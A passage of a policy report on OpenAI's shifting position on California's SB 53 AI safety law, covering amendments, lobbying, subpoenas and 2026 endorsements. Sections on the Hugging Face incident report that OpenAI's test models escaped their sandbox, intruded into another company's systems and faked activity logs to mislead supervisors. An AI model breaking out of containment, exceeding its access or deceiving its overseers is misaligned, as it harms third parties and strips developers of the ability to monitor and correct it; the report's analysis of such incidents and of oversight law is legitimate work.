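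- They took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature recommendations each year.
- They let companies report the risks of internal use confidentially to OES instead of publishing them.
- They exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Removing the audits was probably the most important of these changes, because it left the state without a regular independent check on what companies publish. The committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. According to nomadsvagabonds, the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold on August 29, 18 days after Lehane's letter.

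That timing does not show that OpenAI caused the changes. The privacy committee wrote that the changes were meant to address "opposition concerns" but did not attribute any of them to OpenAI. Lehane's letter mentions neither audits nor the size of penalties. It asks for relief for smaller developers, which the higher revenue threshold provided, but OpenAI's revenue was far above both the old and new thresholds.

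The same three business groups welcomed the amendments but argued that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose a penalty.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

OpenAI's executives deny that the company opposed the bill. "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards," Kwon wrote in October 2025, in a post that thezvi reproduces. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing state and federal standards. Calvin replied that he "literally laughed out loud" at Lehane's description. OpenAI later claimed to have supported the law, and in August 2026 it asked the state for stronger rules, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity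 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The official record offers limited support for Kwon's denial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of September 11, 2025, lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent of the bill. It lists TechNet, a technology trade group, as opposed unless amended. A Senate floor analysis with positions as of September 9 lists TechNet as an opponent and also omits OpenAI.

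These lists include only groups that registered a position, and they can be out of date. For example, the Senate's list of supporters omits Anthropic, but the Assembly committee's list from two days later includes it. A company can also try to change a bill without registering for or against it, as OpenAI did by writing to the governor.

Lobbying records are of limited help because California requires companies to disclose which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* puts TechNet's lobbying spending at roughly $200,000 in the first half of 2025, but this figure is not specific to SB 53. A trade group's position also doesn't prove what any one member wanted, because members can disagree with the group or with each other.

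News coverage does not settle the matter either. In *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Nolan (2025) reports that several AI companies lobbied against SB 53 but does not name them, and says only that OpenAI "did not endorse" the bill.

In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, Anthropic supported SB 53 while agreeing with OpenAI that Congress would ideally set the rules and that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable. It wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic, OpenAI and others already followed. Without such a law, it argued, companies might disclose less as competition increased. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept state rules until there were federal ones, while OpenAI wanted California to accept voluntary federal agreements instead.

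The disagreement between Kwon and Calvin is partly about what counts as opposition. Kwon openly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025 OpenAI registered no position on SB 53 and Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto it, so Kwon's denial is accurate in a formal sense. But "comments for harmonization" is a very mild description of a request that would have exempted OpenAI from the bill's requirements. A company that asks for such an exemption is resisting the bill as it applies to itself, even if it does not mind the bill passing. Lehane's claim to have improved the bill is harder to check. The federal-equivalence clause resembles a small part of what he requested, but neither the committee nor Newsom attributed it to OpenAI.

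### The subpoena to Encode

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, which had three full-time employees, and on Calvin personally. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The subpoenas came from a separate dispute, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit mission and its plan to restructure. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Most of OpenAI's nine requests concerned Musk, Encode's funding or OpenAI's restructuring, but the seventh sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". That request covered any coordination with Musk on the bill but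 was not limited to it.

Calvin made the request public on October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and had no right to his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had no part in SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents.

Kwon answered that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said lawyers commonly begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. OpenAI's outside law firm had told the company that the process server called Calvin in advance to arrange the delivery.

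OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode's work, since Encode had entered the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI. That does not explain why OpenAI needed every document about SB 53, including those with no connection to Musk. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so its interest in the bill was not just an accident of legal drafting. This does not prove that OpenAI intended to intimidate Calvin, but such a broad demand could burden a three-person organization regardless of intent.

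OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported SB 53, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. Kwon pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention the bill, which is some evidence that OpenAI was mainly concerned with the lawsuit and restructuring. Johnston objected that his group, unlike Encode, had played no part in the Musk case. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great". He argued that OpenAI had a legitimate interest in AI regulation but should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

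When SB 53 was signed, OpenAI told news outlets that it was pleased California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Nolan reports. But the law creates such a path only for incident reporting.

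## 2026: OpenAI supports SB 53 and asks for it to be strengthened

In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept federal and European agreements in place of the state's own rules. By the summer of 2026, it was encouraging states to pass frontier safety laws, as long as the laws were much the same from state to state. Lehane (2026) set out this policy on July 15 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and called it "reverse federalism".

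### Reverse federalism

Under Lehane's plan, several large states would first pass laws that "mirror one another". Companies would then in practice follow one set of rules across the country, and Congress would later adopt those rules as a national standard. The state laws would all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane credited California with the disclosure rules and Illinois with the audits, and said New York had shown that a second state could adopt California's approach.

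The essay repeats many of OpenAI's arguments against state regulation from 2024 and 2025. Lehane wrote that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts with access to classified systems. He also warned that extra provisions, which legislators often add to win votes, could lead to "policy creep" and a regulatory patchwork.

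States could therefore copy the common core but should hesitate to add to it. The audits do not fit this advice well, because SB 53 does not require them and they would not be in the core if Illinois had simply copied California. In September, Lehane was more open to additions, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

### New York and Illinois

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* compared California's bill with New York's RAISE Act in September 2025, before either governor had signed. New York's bill required companies to report incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, while California's legislators had weakened a similar rule on hacking so that it applied only when someone was physically hurt. New York has since amended its act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026). Lehane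 lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but does not say when that support began or which version he means.

OpenAI's switch in Illinois is better evidence of a change in its position than its support for the New York act. The company first supported SB 3444, which would have shielded AI developers from liability. It later dropped that support and backed SB 315, which gives developers a new duty by requiring audits.

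### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21.

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His conclusion makes sense under the first three parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which all require actual harm. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, and nothing public suggests damage of more than $1 billion.

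The fourth part is harder to dismiss because it does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models' capabilities and risks, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer.

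KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer. According to KQED, OpenAI's test measured how well models could hack, and nobody had told them to leave the test environment. The exclusion therefore arguably doesn't cover a model that fakes its logs during a hacking test.

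OpenAI's better defense is that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The models were looking for answers to a test, and OpenAI had switched off safety filters that its released models have. But models that can attack another company and mislead the people supervising them might do much more damage with a different target. Snow's reading of the law is reasonable, but the text does not require it.

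The models were not exempt just because they were unreleased. The California Legislature directed OES to ask in its incident reports whether an event was associated with internal use of a model, so legislators anticipated incidents before release.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It probably came closer to doing so than SB 53, because it did not require actual harm. But it still required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument about the incident's seriousness.

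### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). The team asked for the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

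*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined the incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description closely. If the amendment had been in force, OpenAI would have had to watch the models during the test and contain them better.

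Monitoring might have made a difference. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But a duty to monitor helps only if the monitoring is effective, and OpenAI already said that it supervised its tests. The amendment would have turned a company practice into a legal duty, which the Attorney General could enforce if the legislature extended the penalty section to cover it.

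The August proposal, as Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, would add a duty to monitor but leave the harm requirement in SB 53's definition unchanged. OpenAI might therefore have detected the July incident sooner and still have had nothing to report to OES. On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had also advocated in California for requiring prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems a model enters without authorization. That would inform the victim, but not necessarily the state or the public. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion, but it would have learned who was responsible.

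OpenAI also did not ask California to require audits, although Lehane had listed them five weeks earlier among the core requirements that states should share. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's monitoring worked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the incident, but only because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that the company limited their review to 18 days of activity and that they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

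OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time for a new bill. No such amendment to SB 53 seems to have been introduced before the deadline. The next session opens on December 7, and Wiener is leaving for Congress, so another legislator will have to take up the request. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

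### The four endorsements

In the September 9 post, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four other California bills, which the legislature had already passed:

| Bill | What it does | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | Not established here |
| AB 1405 | Sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Not established here |
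| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, audits and other protections for young users of companion chatbots | Signed September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards | Signed September 30 |

Newsom signed at least two of the four bills. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he signed SB 1119 the day after Lehane's post. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AB 1864 among the bills he signed on September 30.

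Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past, though he did not say which, and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". That reason makes sense for the bills on auditors and gene synthesis, but it explains less about OpenAI's support for SB 1119, which the company had lobbied to shape. In a letter to Newsom on August 28, OpenAI (2026) praised SB 1119 for preserving teenagers' access to AI and allowing responsible uses of chatbot memory.

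OpenAI endorsed SB 813, but Lehane still preferred that the federal government require independent assessments, and he supported the California bill because Congress had not acted. SB 813 does not require developers, including OpenAI, to use the assessors.

The same post says OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This is true of 2026 but misleading about 2025, when the company sought an exemption from the bill's requirements.

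### Allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53

The first public allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, said the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Altman had called the model the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra protections against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

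OpenAI answered that the protections applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute measures. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Calvin replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous.

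The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which is that a company writes the framework it must follow and can use its own unclear drafting as a defense. OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt by revising the framework before the release and publishing its reasons. The law's good-faith exception would not help the company, because it covers false statements and not the separate duty to follow the framework. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

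Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She did not accuse OpenAI of a particular violation.

On October 1, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena. Bonta sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

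The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, failing to comply with them could also violate SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other laws, so the caption does not rule out a role for SB 53 in the case.

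The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. Neither the lawsuit nor the Midas Project's complaint is a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

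### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's explanation is that its models became more capable. The August request supports this explanation because it closely matches what went wrong in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

But the incident cannot explain the whole change. Lehane published his essay on reverse federalism six days before OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack, and by then he was already praising the California, New York and Illinois laws. The lack of a federal law explains that earlier step better. According to Forlini, Lehane wrote favorably in 2025 about Congress's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Those efforts failed, and matching state laws became the next best way to avoid a patchwork.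 Lehane says nearly as much when he recommends state action "in the absence of" a national framework.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI had another motive. He said stronger rules would cost money, which OpenAI could afford more easily than new competitors, giving it a "moat". OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025, it argued against state rules by citing the burden on small companies.

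The argument that SB 53 protects OpenAI from competition is weak as the law stands, because its thresholds exempt startups from most of its duties. Amendments that kept those thresholds would mostly burden Anthropic, Google and other large rivals. Kimura's concern would be stronger if California later extended the rules to smaller companies. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

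The request may also have helped OpenAI's reputation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, by showing regulators and investors that the company wanted safer development. In November, Pusateri responded to Bonta's lawsuit partly by citing OpenAI's willingness to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". The company clearly found its new position useful in its defense, but that does not prove it adopted it for that purpose.

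Forlini reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed state AI laws. The money was his own, so it is not evidence of company policy, but it gives critics reason to ask whether OpenAI's leadership shares Lehane's enthusiasm for state legislation.

### The federal bills

OpenAI still wants Congress to make the main rules. In July, Lehane called proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, among others, a productive step and said many of their provisions deserved support. He wanted CAISI to be at the center of federal testing, and he also wanted mandatory audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections. In September, he asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, but endorsed no bill by name. He said OpenAI expected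 to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and that the rules should cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which resembles the licensing Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

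None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so each would set a national minimum, whereas Lehane had looked forward to "a single national frontier safety regime" in his July essay. If Congress passed one of them, California could keep any stricter parts of SB 53 and add the monitoring and security duties that OpenAI requested in August.
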